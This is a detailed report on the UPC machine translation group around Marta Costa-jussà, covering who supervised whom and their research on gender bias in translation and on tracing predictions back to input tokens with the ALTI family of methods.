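# Marta R. Costa-jussà's students and collaborators at UPC: their work on gender bias and interpretability, and where it went

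## Who worked with Costa-jussà, and what counts as influence

Marta R. Costa-jussà is a machine translation researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. She received her doctorate from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona in 2008 and later worked at UPC and in Paris, São Paulo, Singapore, Mexico and Edinburgh, according to *Keynote Speakers*, the speaker list for EACL, a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. She joined Meta in February 2022. By 2026 she and David Dale were joint technical leads of a translation system covering more than 1,600 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) credits her with directing the system's evaluation overall.

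In her last years at UPC, Costa-jussà supervised and published with a group of younger researchers, mainly Christine Basta, Carlos Escolano, Javier Ferrando and Gerard I. Gállego. In some papers they measured how translation systems handle gender, and in others they built tools for working out which input words led a model to a given output. This report also covers Ioannis Tsiamas and Belen Alastruey, because both went on to work at FAIR.

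Part of the money came from LUNAR, a project on multilingual translation for which the European Research Council gave Costa-jussà 1,498,723 euros, according to the European Commission's grant record (CORDIS, *Lifelong UNiversal lAnguage Representation*). The plans for LUNAR already included gender bias in September 2020, when UPC announced the award. UPC (2020) promised that the project would report and reduce bias in translation, and gave the example of a system that always makes the English word "nurse" feminine and "doctor" masculine.

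### How a translation model uses its input

Nearly all of this research concerns the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Gállego Olsina's master's thesis, *End-to-end Speech Translation with Self-supervised Speech Representations* (2020), traces how researchers arrived at it. In early neural translation systems, an encoder went through the source sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder then produced the translation word by word from that vector. One vector could not hold enough information about a whole sentence, so researchers added attention, an auxiliary network that lets the decoder draw on all of the encoder's intermediate states. The Transformer kept the encoder and decoder but replaced the word-by-word pass through the source with self-attention, which lets tokens (words or pieces of words) exchange information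 directly.

Take the English sentence "The doctor finished her shift", which should become "La doctora terminó su turno" in Spanish. Each token starts as a vector, to which the network adds a second vector marking its position, because self-attention alone ignores word order. In every layer the network computes three new vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i places on token j is

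a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens m. The weights for one token add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. If "doctor" places a large weight on "her", a good part of the value vector for "her" ends up in the vector for "doctor". Several such calculations run in parallel. A residual connection then adds the token's old vector back in, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately before the next layer starts.

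The decoder is built much like the encoder, but its tokens can draw only on earlier tokens of the translation, since the later ones do not exist yet, and each of its layers has an additional attention step over the encoder's output. When the model picks "doctora", it can therefore use both the English sentence and the Spanish prefix "La". Most large language models have no separate encoder and process the prompt and their own output as one sequence in a single stack of layers.

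After a few layers, the vector for "doctor" depends on the sentence around it. Researchers call this a contextual embedding, unlike older word embeddings, which gave "doctor" the same numbers everywhere. The vector can include evidence of the doctor's gender from a word like "her", but it can also include whatever association between doctors and men the network learned from its training text.

Input attribution estimates how much each input token contributed to a predicted token and gives each one a score. A high score on "her" for the prediction "doctora" would suggest that the model used the right evidence. If "La" scored high instead, that would suggest the model had already settled the gender when it produced "La", so "La" would be the prediction to examine. Attention weights are not enough to provide these scores because they leave out the residual connection and much else that happens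 inside a layer, which is why the UPC group developed its own method, ALTI. An attribution method also has to be faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what actually drove the prediction. One common check is to remove the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the prediction changes.

### Theses, directors and later posts

The tie to Costa-jussà is clearest for Basta. *Gender bias in natural language processing*, the doctoral thesis Basta completed at UPC in 2022, lists Costa-jussà as advisor and José A. R. Fonollosa as tutor. (In the Spanish system, the advisor guides the research and the tutor links the candidate to the doctoral programme.) The two women kept publishing together after Costa-jussà left for Meta. The ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, lists both on a 2024 overview of a shared task on gender bias in translation. Basta's post after the doctorate is unconfirmed.

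Tsiamas's recorded thesis directors are Fonollosa and Costa-jussà. His thesis, "Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation", also covers evaluation that accounts for prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech). UPC's *Doctoral thesis defense* (2026), a notice from July, set the defence for 18 September 2026. It probably took place, but this is unconfirmed. By then he had contributed to large projects at FAIR. Alastruey and colleagues credit him with leading the development of BLASER 3, a model that estimates the quality of a translation without comparing it to a human one.

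Costa-jussà supervised Gállego's master's thesis, dated September 2020. He tested three pre-trained speech encoders as a front end for a Transformer that translates English speech into French text, and reported that the system fell short of the baseline. The thesis was part of AMALEU, another multilingual translation project of the UPC group. In it, Gállego thanked Costa-jussà for introducing him to research and Escolano for his help as a teammate, and listed experiments he planned for his doctorate. It is unconfirmed who directed that doctorate and whether he has defended it.

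Escolano received his UPC doctorate in 2022 for "Learning multilingual and multimodal representations with language-specific encoders and decoders for machine translation", according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Carlos Escolano Peinado*. The centre employs him as a research engineer on translation for Spain's official languages and for languages with little data. UPF's *New Doctor Euan McGill, Congrats!!* (2026) lists his affiliation as UPC when he sat on an examining committee that February. His thesis director is unconfirmed, but Costa-jussà is the natural guess because the title nearly describes her LUNAR project. UPC presented LUNAR as a remedy for languages that do badly when all languages share one encoder and one decoder. LUNAR gives each language its own encoder and decoder, all sharing an intermediate representation. This requires 2n modules for n languages, while a separate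 system for every translation direction requires n(n − 1) systems. For ten languages, that is 20 modules instead of 90 systems. Escolano also wrote a 2021 paper on the subject with Costa-jussà, Fonollosa and Mikel Artetxe.

Ferrando's documented link to Costa-jussà consists of joint papers, starting with a 2020 study of gender bias in multilingual translation written with her, Escolano, Basta and two others. On his undated personal page, he describes himself as a final-year doctoral student at UPC and a research engineer at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, with past internships at FAIR, Apple and Amazon. It is not confirmed who directed his thesis or whether he has defended it.

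Alastruey's doctoral status is also unconfirmed. She was publishing with Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà by 2022. Her later papers, listed under *Belen Alastruey* in the ACL Anthology, include one on a tool that counts masculine and feminine nouns for people in translation data. At FAIR she led work on the encoder-decoder version of Omnilingual MT.

To call all six "Costa-jussà's doctoral students" would therefore go beyond the evidence. That description is documented for Basta and Tsiamas.

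### Fonollosa, Webster and Nanda

Even where Costa-jussà certainly supervised a student, another senior researcher was also involved. The UPC Machine Translation group says it began in 2002, six years before she finished her doctorate at the same university, and UPC counts Fonollosa among the professors who led translation research there from that time. He was Basta's tutor and is Tsiamas's co-director. Basta thanks him for his patience with her questions about both research and teaching, so his role was more than administrative.

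The ACL Anthology lists thirteen papers from 2021 to 2024 under *Gerard I. Gállego*. Costa-jussà co-wrote twelve of them. Fonollosa co-wrote four, all on speech translation, but none of the papers on tracing predictions back to the input, nor the one on gender bias. For those two subjects, Costa-jussà is the senior figure to look at, at least going by author lists.

Basta also thanks Kellie Webster, a researcher at Google, as a mentor. It is unconfirmed whether this was part of an internship there. I don't know how to separate Webster's ideas from Costa-jussà's in Basta's thesis, and quite possibly Basta doesn't either, because Webster and Costa-jussà were already working together. CORDIS lists among LUNAR's publications the proceedings of a 2020 workshop on gender bias in language processing, which the two edited with Christian Hardmeier and Will Radford, and a 2021 guide to writing bias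 statements by the same four and Su Lin Blodgett. Google had also given Costa-jussà faculty research awards two years running, according to FIB's *Marta Ruiz Costa-Jussà, awarded with a Starting Grant from the ERC* (2020).

Ferrando's second mentor was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who supervised him through MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety. Nanda is known for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a model rather than only score its inputs. Ferrando describes his own research in the same terms. But in 2024 he also published a mechanistic study of verb agreement in a language model, covering English and Spanish, with Costa-jussà as his only co-author. Both mentors are therefore plausible influences on his move from translation to language models, along with his own interests and the field's shift in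 the same direction.

### Four kinds of evidence

Supervision is the most formal evidence of influence. It shows regular contact and responsibility for a piece of work, but not who had the idea, and students also teach their supervisors. It is also evidence only for the topic supervised. Costa-jussà supervised Gállego's thesis on speech encoders, for example, but that does little to explain his part in ALTI two years later.

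Joint authorship ties people to a particular result but usually doesn't show who did what, since a co-author may have designed the method or commented on a draft. Contribution statements give some of this information. For example, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a FAIR paper on representing sentences from many languages in one shared space, credits Tsiamas with implementing and analysing the extension to more languages and Costa-jussà with its technical supervision.

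When other researchers reuse a method, the link is visible in their work, so it can be traced without relying on anyone's memory or gratitude. The UPC group borrowed in this way when Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego built WinoST, a spoken test of gender bias, from WinoMT, an existing set of written sentences. Reuse still does not show that the method changed a decision or that the borrowers needed it. It is also weaker evidence of influence when the borrowers include the inventors, because a FAIR team with Costa-jussà on it that applies a UPC method may just be continuing her own work. Adoption by a team with no UPC ties would be much stronger evidence.

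Moves between institutions are easy to document, but they are limited evidence of influence because people may change subject when they change employer. Costa-jussà, Tsiamas and Alastruey all went from UPC to FAIR, and Ferrando interned there. However, the 2026 credits for Tsiamas and Alastruey are mostly for translation models, sentence representations and quality estimation, and none are for input attribution. Influence can also run the other way. Many of the later UPC papers have an author employed by Meta, so a method that appears in both places may not have started at UPC.

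## How the group measured and explained gender bias in translation

The phrase "gender bias" covers three problems in the UPC group's papers. A contextual embedding may associate an occupation with one gender, so that the vector for "nurse" lies close to the vectors of feminine words. A translation may give a person the wrong gender, as when "The doctor finished her shift" is translated with a masculine word for "doctor". And a system may translate text about men better overall than text about women, including the words unrelated to gender. A system can have one of these problems without the others, so a good score on a test for one is little evidence about the rest.

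### WinoMT and its three scores

Most of the group's figures on gender errors come from WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). It combines two older sets of English sentences, 3,888 in all, in which a pronoun refers to a person identified only by role. For example, in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," "she" is the developer, so a Spanish translation needs a feminine article and noun. Because the English noun has no gender marking, the system has to connect it to the pronoun to get the gender right.

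The person is a man in 1,826 sentences, a woman in 1,822 and of unspecified gender in 240. The gender fits the occupation's stereotype in 1,584 sentences and goes against the stereotype in another 1,584. The developer sentence is anti-stereotypical, and replacing "she" with "he" would make it stereotypical.

Scoring is automatic. A program matches the English words to the translated ones, finds the word for "developer" and reads its gender from the article or the ending. Gender accuracy is the share of sentences in which that gender is correct. The other two scores are gaps between F1 scores:

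F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

delta-G = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

delta-S = F1(stereotypical) − F1(anti-stereotypical)

For the masculine F1, precision (P) is the share of people translated as masculine who are men, and recall (R) is the share of men whom the system translated as masculine.

A system that translated everyone as masculine would have an accuracy of 47%, because 47% of the sentences are about men. Its delta-G would be about 64 points, but its delta-S would be close to zero, since it would get female nurses wrong just as often as female developers. A low delta-S is therefore good only if the other two scores are good as well.

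Stanovsky and colleagues found that Google Translate got the gender right in 53.1% of cases when translating into Spanish. When they added "pretty" to mentions of women and "handsome" to mentions of men, accuracy rose to 63.5%, so a stereotyped adjective helped where the pronoun alone had not. Native speakers also checked samples of the automatic scoring. It matched their annotations 87% of the time, and the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

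### Gender in contextual embeddings

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, examined word vectors directly, without any translation. They compared results from ELMo, a 2018 language model, with published figures for word2vec, an older, non-contextual method.

They first swapped words such as "he" and "she" in real sentences and computed how the vectors changed. They took the main direction of change, g, as the gender direction. They then measured direct bias as the average of |cos(w, g)| over the vectors w of occupation words, in sentences without an explicitly gendered word like "he". This was 0.03 for ELMo and 0.08 for word2vec. They also sorted words with a strong gender association, such as "bridal" and "cigar", into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' gender associations 70.1% of the time, compared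 with 99.9% for the older embeddings.

Two other measures were less encouraging. A classifier trained on 1,000 gender-associated words predicted the association of 4,000 others with 85.56% accuracy. Occupations with the same stereotype still lay close together. The correlation between an occupation's own bias and that of its neighbours was 0.89, up from 0.774 for the older embeddings. The paper's abstract calls contextual embeddings less biased, but its conclusion describes the results as mixed. The conclusion is the better summary, especially since the word2vec figures come from other researchers' experiments on different text.

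Basta later repeated the tests on talks, news, medical texts and parliamentary debates. The classifier stayed above 80% on all four, but the neighbour measure was much less reliable. On the talks it gave 0.16 or 0.50 depending on which layers of ELMo she used, and on the medical texts it always gave exactly 1. The medical texts contained only 68 of the occupations, fewer than the 100 neighbours the measure requires. So there is good evidence that ELMo's vectors contain gender stereotypes, but weak evidence that the vectors strengthen them.

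She also extended the study to Spanish, where every noun has a grammatical gender, so a word's vector can be feminine without reflecting a stereotype. After subtracting a direction for grammatical gender, she measured a direct bias of 0.1215 for the feminine forms of occupations and 0.0572 for the masculine forms.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* that a program that works out what pronouns refer to inherited ELMo's gender bias when it used ELMo's vectors.

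### One shared encoder or one per language

The group could compare the usual shared model, which has a single encoder, decoder and vocabulary for all languages, with Escolano's model, which has a separate encoder and decoder for each language. In *Multilingual Machine Translation*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2020) describe how these separate modules learn to work together. Training cycles through the translation directions, pairing the English encoder with the German decoder, then with the French one, and so on. The English encoder must therefore produce vectors that every decoder can use, even though the modules share no parameters.

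To add Russian, they trained a new Russian encoder while keeping the trained English decoder fixed, then trained a Russian decoder while keeping the English encoder fixed. This took a day, while retraining the shared model took a week. On the original languages, the separate modules scored an average of 0.40 points higher in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The shared model scored 1.39 points higher on zero-shot translation, which is between language pairs with no direct training examples.

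### The architecture study

Costa-jussà, Escolano, Basta, Ferrando and two others then tested both designs and ordinary bilingual systems on WinoMT. They released the results as a preprint, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020), and later published the study at the AAAI conference as *Interpreting Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2022). Both versions include results for systems trained on English, German, Spanish and French, and the preprint also includes results with Russian added. The table gives gender accuracy in per cent for translation from English.

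| Into | Bilingual | Shared, no Russian | Language-specific, no Russian | Shared, with Russian | Language-specific, with Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.10 | 53.86 | 56.28 | 51.65 | 65.48 |
| Spanish | 46.00 | 51.67 | 54.19 | 44.78 | 57.90 |
| French | 42.18 | 45.55 | 45.81 | 43.67 | 49.10 |
| Russian | 35.50 | – | – | 35.44 | 32.07 |

The largest improvements are in the preprint. With Russian in training, switching from the shared model to the language-specific one raised Spanish accuracy from 44.78% to 57.90% and lowered delta-G from 43.35 to 14.60. But delta-S rose from 6.82 to 21.47, partly because the shared model had made so many people masculine that stereotypes could have little effect on its accuracy. The 21-point gap is still a problem, because it means the language-specific model was much more reliable for people who fitted the stereotype.

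None of those figures is in the published version. There, the language-specific model raises Spanish accuracy from 51.67% to 54.19%, lowers delta-G from 24.77 to 20.73 and raises delta-S from 5.49 to 7.64. In French, it raises accuracy by 0.26 points, or about ten sentences, and its delta-G is worse (28.45 against 24.99). The evidence for the published subtitle, "Multilingual Architecture Matters", is therefore much thinner than in the preprint. Each system also has only one result, so it is hard to tell whether a second training run would reproduce the 2.5-point gain in Spanish.

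Russian is an exception, since the shared model did slightly better there. But all three Russian systems scored well below the 47% that a system would get by translating everyone as masculine, so their ranking probably means little.

The bilingual systems' results are a bigger problem for the argument. These systems share nothing with other languages, so if sharing alone caused the errors, they should have done best everywhere. They came last in Spanish and French, although the German one reached 64.10%, far ahead of both multilingual systems in the published comparison.

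The two multilingual designs may also have differed in ways other than sharing parameters across languages. Without Russian, their BLEU scores match those of two systems in an earlier paper by Escolano and colleagues to two decimal places. In that paper, the shared system had a dropout of 0.1 and the language-specific one 0.3. (Dropout switches off a random share of the network during training.) The language-specific system also used the same word vectors in a language's encoder and decoder, while the shared one did not. Costa-jussà and colleagues give dropout as 0.3 throughout, which could be a mistake in the description, or they may have retrained the systems. If these are the same systems, the difference in dropout matters because Kellie Webster (Basta's mentor at Google) and others, whom the study cites, found that more dropout improved how language models handled gender stereotypes.

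### Two explanations, and whether they show a cause

Costa-jussà and colleagues offered two explanations for the advantage of separate encoders. One is that the encoder's vectors contain more information about gender. They trained a classifier on 1,000 WinoMT sentences to predict from a single vector whether the person was male, female or neutral, and tested it on the other 2,888. They did this for the occupation word and the "The" before it. "The" is the same for everyone, so any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence. The classifier did better with the language-specific encoder on both words. Among the bilingual systems, it did best on English-German by about 30%, in line with that system's high gender accuracy.

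The other explanation concerns where the decoder gets its information. As attention weights alone can mislead, the researchers multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

contribution of source token i at step t = ‖α_ti f(h_i)‖

Here α_ti is the attention weight and f(h_i) is the encoder's vector for the token after the attention step transforms it. They measured these contributions at the point where the decoder chooses the article, such as "el" or "la". Over 100 sentences, the shared model drew more on "The" and the occupation, while the language-specific model drew more on the rest of the sentence, which contains the pronoun. This analysis covers a single attention step, whereas the group's later method, ALTI, follows the input through the layers.

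Both analyses find that two things occur together in a handful of systems, which does not establish a cause, and some results do not fit. In the preprint, adding Russian changed the classifier's scores only slightly, with effects ranging from a 1% gain to a 3% loss, yet gender accuracy for the language-specific German system rose by more than nine points. Basta found a larger mismatch in a later experiment on news translation. Removing a residual connection from the middle encoder layers cut the classifier's accuracy on occupations from 73.35% to 45.10%, while gender accuracy went from 46.5% to 46.6%. The original system may have had the gender information but barely used it, since its gender accuracy was no better than if it had translated everyone as masculine.

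The attention account is also too flexible to explain much, because it attributes the same scores to opposite patterns. The preprint says the bilingual Spanish system does badly because its attention is too spread out, while the published version says its attention is too concentrated on "The". Both observations may be correct, since the two versions look at different layers.

A causal test would change only the gender information in the encoder's vectors and see whether the translation changed. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, studied how information passes from encoder to decoder and reduced gender bias by modifying the training loss, the error score that training is designed to minimise. This intervention changed the whole training process, so it cannot isolate the encoder's gender information as the cause.

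### Why gender in an embedding can be good or bad

In her 2019 ELMo study, Basta treated a classifier's success at predicting gender from embeddings as evidence of bias, because the classifier was predicting a word's gender association, for example that "cigar" is masculine. She and her co-authors treated such success as a strength in the architecture study, where the classifier was predicting the gender of the person in a particular sentence.

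WinoMT has about as many stereotypical cases as anti-stereotypical ones, so knowing that nurses are usually women would help a classifier little, and it needs evidence from the context. Basta similarly holds that the vector for "doctor" should contain no gender information in "my friend is a doctor", but that such information is useful once the sentence gives a hint. The vector can still contain the stereotype even if the WinoMT score is high, and detecting it requires testing sentences with no gender cue.

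### Adding context

If systems go wrong because they miss the context, more context might help. Basta tested this on English-Spanish translation with about 1.4 million sentences of parliamentary debate. One system received each sentence together with another from the same document, and a second system received each sentence with a tag giving the speaker's gender. The extra sentence raised accuracy on WinoMT from 56.0% to 61.0%, and lowered delta-G from 18.7 to 12.2 and delta-S from 12.0 to 9.2. The tag made all three scores worse, with accuracy falling to 52.5%.

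WinoMT sentences have neither a neighbouring sentence nor a speaker tag, so the systems translated them without the extra information. The improvement must therefore come from something the first system learned in training, possibly a tendency to use more distant context. The tagged system may have learned to rely on a tag that was missing from the test. Basta did not test either explanation.

Her second attempt gave each sentence a vector summarising its whole document. On news, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 45.9%, while delta-G improved from 35.6 to 33.2 and delta-S from 3.7 to 2.9. These changes are small and much less convincing than the result with the extra sentence, and the system still translated most people as masculine.

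### WinoST and the limits of speech translation

WinoST, the spoken version of WinoMT that Gállego helped build, appeared in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (2020). An American woman recorded all the WinoMT sentences, about six hours of audio. As in WinoMT, the evidence for the gender of the person described is in the words. Because the set has only one voice, it cannot show whether a system also uses the speaker's gender as a cue.

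Basta reports that a speech translation system trained on TED talks had a gender accuracy of 51.0% in German, 45.2% in Spanish, 43.2% in French and 37.3% in Italian. The best commercial text systems in the original WinoMT study had reached 74.1%, 59.4%, 63.6% and 42.4%.

Basta warns that the speech translation systems were too poor for an accurate measurement of bias, so the results don't establish that speech translation is more biased. If a system fails to recognize the word "carpenter", its translation may not mention a carpenter whose gender the test could check. Such errors also affected her speech recognition results. The English transcripts scored 74.5% overall, but 680 of them had a misspelled occupation. Without those, the pronouns were correct 98.72% of the time, so very little of the apparent gender error in the transcripts was related to gender.

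### Real sentences, real people and more than two genders

Stanovsky and colleagues warned from the start that WinoMT's artificial sentences could introduce their own biases and that developers could easily tune a system to such a small test. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and others criticised WinoMT for unnatural sentences and logical failures. Costa-jussà and colleagues accepted the criticism, said these flaws could slightly affect their conclusions and promised tests on real text.

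Some errors on WinoMT have as much to do with vocabulary as with a system's gender bias. "Sastre", Spanish for tailor, has no feminine form, and the shortened article in the French "l'analyste" doesn't show gender. "Krankenschwester", the everyday German word for a nurse, contains the word for sister. But when the UPC researchers examined the occupations that all their systems often got wrong, they found that most of the errors were women translated as men, which these word forms can't fully explain.

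Basta answered the objection about artificial text with a toolkit that collects sentences from Wikipedia biographies, with equal numbers about men and women in each occupation. The toolkit also let her study the remaining kind of bias, unequal translation quality. Volunteers corrected the translations in a set of 524 sentences about 286 people, covering English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic. Three public translation models did as well or better on the men's biographies whenever they translated to or from English. Two of the three did better on the women's biographies when translating from Russian. The set is small, and the men's and women's biographies are different texts, so some of these gaps may exist because one half is harder to translate.

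Using biographies still leaves gender binary, and Basta calls this restriction to men and women a significant limitation of the thesis. WinoMT's 240 neutral sentences are of limited help, because the system often has to choose a masculine or feminine form in Spanish or French anyway. The tests count wrong articles and endings, but they don't measure how much work a woman has to do to correct a translation about herself, or whether a reader is misinformed.

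Much of this discussion took place at the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, which the group helped to run. Basta presented the ELMo study at the first workshop, in Florence in 2019. Costa-jussà co-edited the 2020 proceedings, and by 2022 Basta was a co-organiser too. The workshop's website was hosted under the name of TALP, the group's research centre at UPC.

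## How the group traced a prediction back to its input

A full input attribution has to follow information through every layer, which the attention analysis in the gender study did not have to do. By 2021 attention weights had a poor reputation, though they were the obvious starting point because the model already computes them. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes two papers from that year that criticize them. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights largely fail to provide meaningful explanations, and Serrano and Smith called them noisy predictors of importance.

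### What attention weights reveal in translation

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, objected that this criticism mostly concerned models with only an encoder or only a decoder. They studied the attention step that connects the encoder to the decoder, using a six-layer German-English model trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs. They tested it on 508 pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words, and matched each English token to the German token with the largest attention weight. The alignment error rate was 47.7%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++, an older program built for alignment.

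The model's attention to the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop accounted for 60.6% of the errors. The value vectors of these tokens have almost no length, so even an attention weight of 0.9 on one of them adds almost nothing. In effect, the model had learned to skip the source sentence and continue with what the residual connection carries over from the translation so far.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also estimated how much a prediction depended on the source and on the translation so far. They added small random noise to the embeddings of one or the other and measured how much the predicted probability varied. In "ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" depended heavily on the English already written, especially "ladies", and the model's attention was on the final German tokens. Across the test set, 49.1% of adpositions (words like "for" and "by") had more than half their attention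 on the final German tokens, compared with 6.8% of numbers. This makes sense, since "for" is easy to guess after "thanking", while a number has to come from the source.

The evidence supports the claim that attention weights indicate how far the model relies on the source rather than on its own translation. The claim in the paper's full title, that they "largely explain model predictions", is too strong. Even the narrower claim rests on correlations and a detailed analysis of one sentence, because the researchers did not change the attention during translation to see whether the output changed.

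### How ALTI works

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, a method that accounts for the residual connection and the normalisation step (which rescales each vector) as well as attention. All three gave UPC as their affiliation, so at least the basic method clearly originated there. Costa-jussà's affiliation on the two later versions of ALTI is Meta.

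ALTI starts by splitting the output of a layer's attention block into one vector per input token. This is possible because the attention weights are fixed numbers once the model has processed a sentence, which makes the attention output a simple sum. Normalisation also becomes linear if its scaling factor stays at the value it had for that sentence. The new vector for token i is then

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constant

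where T_i(x_j) is everything that token j adds to it. Token i's own term includes the residual connection. Kobayashi and others had published this decomposition in 2021. What ALTI changes is the way of turning the vectors into shares.

For each vector, ALTI computes the Manhattan distance to the output, which is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate:

d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

A vector close to y_i counts as a large contribution. ALTI subtracts the distance from the Manhattan length of y_i, sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, so that the shares add up to 1:

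c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

Suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 1) from the first token and (1, 0) from the second. Their distances from y are 1 and 3, and the length of y is 4. Subtracting each distance from that length gives 3 and 1, so the contributions are 0.75 and 0.25.

These shares apply to one layer only. In the next layer, the vector for the first token is already a mixture, so ALTI multiplies the layers' contribution matrices:

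R = C^L · C^(L−1) · … · C^1

Say that after the first layer, the first token's vector is 0.75 first token and 0.25 second, while the second token's vector is 0.2 first and 0.8 second. If the second layer builds the first token's new vector half from each, the original inputs contribute

first token: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.475

second token: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.525

The second token now contributes slightly more, although neither layer alone gave it more than half of that vector. Scores from a single layer can therefore be misleading about the original words' contributions.

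### Why distance and not length

Kobayashi's method scored each token by the Euclidean length of its vector, and the group's gender study had used a similar measure. Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for using Manhattan distance instead. First, length ignores direction, and the vectors T_i(x_j) point in many different directions, especially in the early layers. Second, Transformer vectors tend to have a few extremely large coordinates, which dominate Euclidean length because it squares every coordinate. Manhattan distance reduces their influence by not squaring them.

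The first problem appears when (3, 1) is instead the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0). The second vector reduces the output, but by length it still gets about 20% of the credit. ALTI gives it zero, because its Manhattan distance from y is 5, more than the length of y. That isn't quite right either, because the token did affect the output and ALTI can't represent a negative influence.

In the group's experiments, switching from length to distance mattered much more than which distance they used. When they tested BERT, a widely used encoder model, on short film-review sentences, length scored 0.134 on comprehensiveness (a measure of faithfulness), while Euclidean distance scored 0.300 and Manhattan distance 0.317.

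### Deletion tests on three models

The researchers tested ALTI on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa, a related model. On three datasets, SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, the model had to judge whether a review was positive or negative. On a fourth dataset, it had to decide whether a hidden verb was singular or plural.

Both measures remove words and record the change in p, the probability of the class the model originally predicted:

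comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without its top k%)]

sufficiency = (1/6) Σ_k [p(x) − p(only the top k% of x)]

Here x is the sentence, the top k% are the tokens with the highest scores, and k takes the values 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. If a method has found the right words, removing them should weaken the prediction and keeping only them should preserve it, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Removing 0% of the tokens changes nothing, so comprehensiveness can't exceed about 0.67.

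The table compares ALTI on BERT with integrated gradients, which was on average the best of the gradient methods in the study. Integrated gradients measures how sensitive the prediction is to each token, averaged over steps from a blank input to the real one.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, ALTI | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Sufficiency, ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
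| SST-2 | 0.223 | 0.317 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| Yelp | 0.111 | 0.255 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| IMDB | 0.214 | 0.308 | 0.060 | 0.031 |
| Verb agreement | 0.315 | 0.372 | 0.171 | 0.088 |

ALTI also did best on all four datasets with the other two models, though sometimes by a small margin. For DistilBERT on verb agreement, its comprehensiveness was 0.382, against 0.372 for the next-best method. The paper gives two figures for BERT on Yelp, 0.255 and 0.221, but ALTI scores highest with either.

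ALTI's explanations varied less than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. This is weaker evidence, since a method that ignored the model would give identical explanations every time.

### Adding the translation so far

ALTI was designed for encoders, but a translation model also uses the words it has already generated. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to cover those words as well as the source sentence. The extended method, ALTI+, splits each decoder layer's output between the encoder's vectors and the residual connection, which carries the translation so far. It then traces the encoder's share back to the source words and divides the residual's share among the earlier output tokens. For "doctora", ALTI+ would give a score for "her",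 a score for "La", and totals for the source sentence and the translation so far.

On the same 508 sentence pairs as in 2021, the new contributions had an alignment error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for attention weights. But the 2021 study had already reached 38.5% by ignoring the final tokens and giving more weight to the more influential attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). The alignment test is therefore weak evidence for the more complicated method. The test also covers only contributions within one layer, and a human-like alignment may not be a faithful explanation.

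The researchers also provoked hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) by inserting an unknown-word token into the partial translation. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score was at least 20 without the token and at most 3 with it. The source's contribution fell sharply in these cases. But the inserted token itself could have caused some of this drop, so it would help to compare the hallucinations with sentences that the model translated correctly despite the token.

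In M2M, a model for 100 languages, the source sentence also contributed much less when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than when it translated the other way. Ferrando and colleagues suggested that the model treats text in a language with little training data somewhat like a disturbed translation, but said this needed more research.

### From vectors to predicted words

Both methods explain the network's final vector, but not why the model chose a particular word, such as "doctora" over "doctor". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with ALTI-Logit. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. Every layer adds something to the final vector, and multiplying each addition by the candidate word's output vector shows how much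 that addition raised or lowered the word's logit.

ALTI then divides each token vector's effect among the original input words. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time", and two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" contributes half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its score is

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6

To explain why a model predicted one word rather than another, ALTI-Logit subtracts the scores for the alternative from those for the predicted word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", subtracting the scores for "have" from those for "has" removes whatever favours both verbs equally and leaves the evidence for the singular. ALTI-Logit correctly identified "report" as the source of that evidence. Unlike ALTI, it can also give negative scores.

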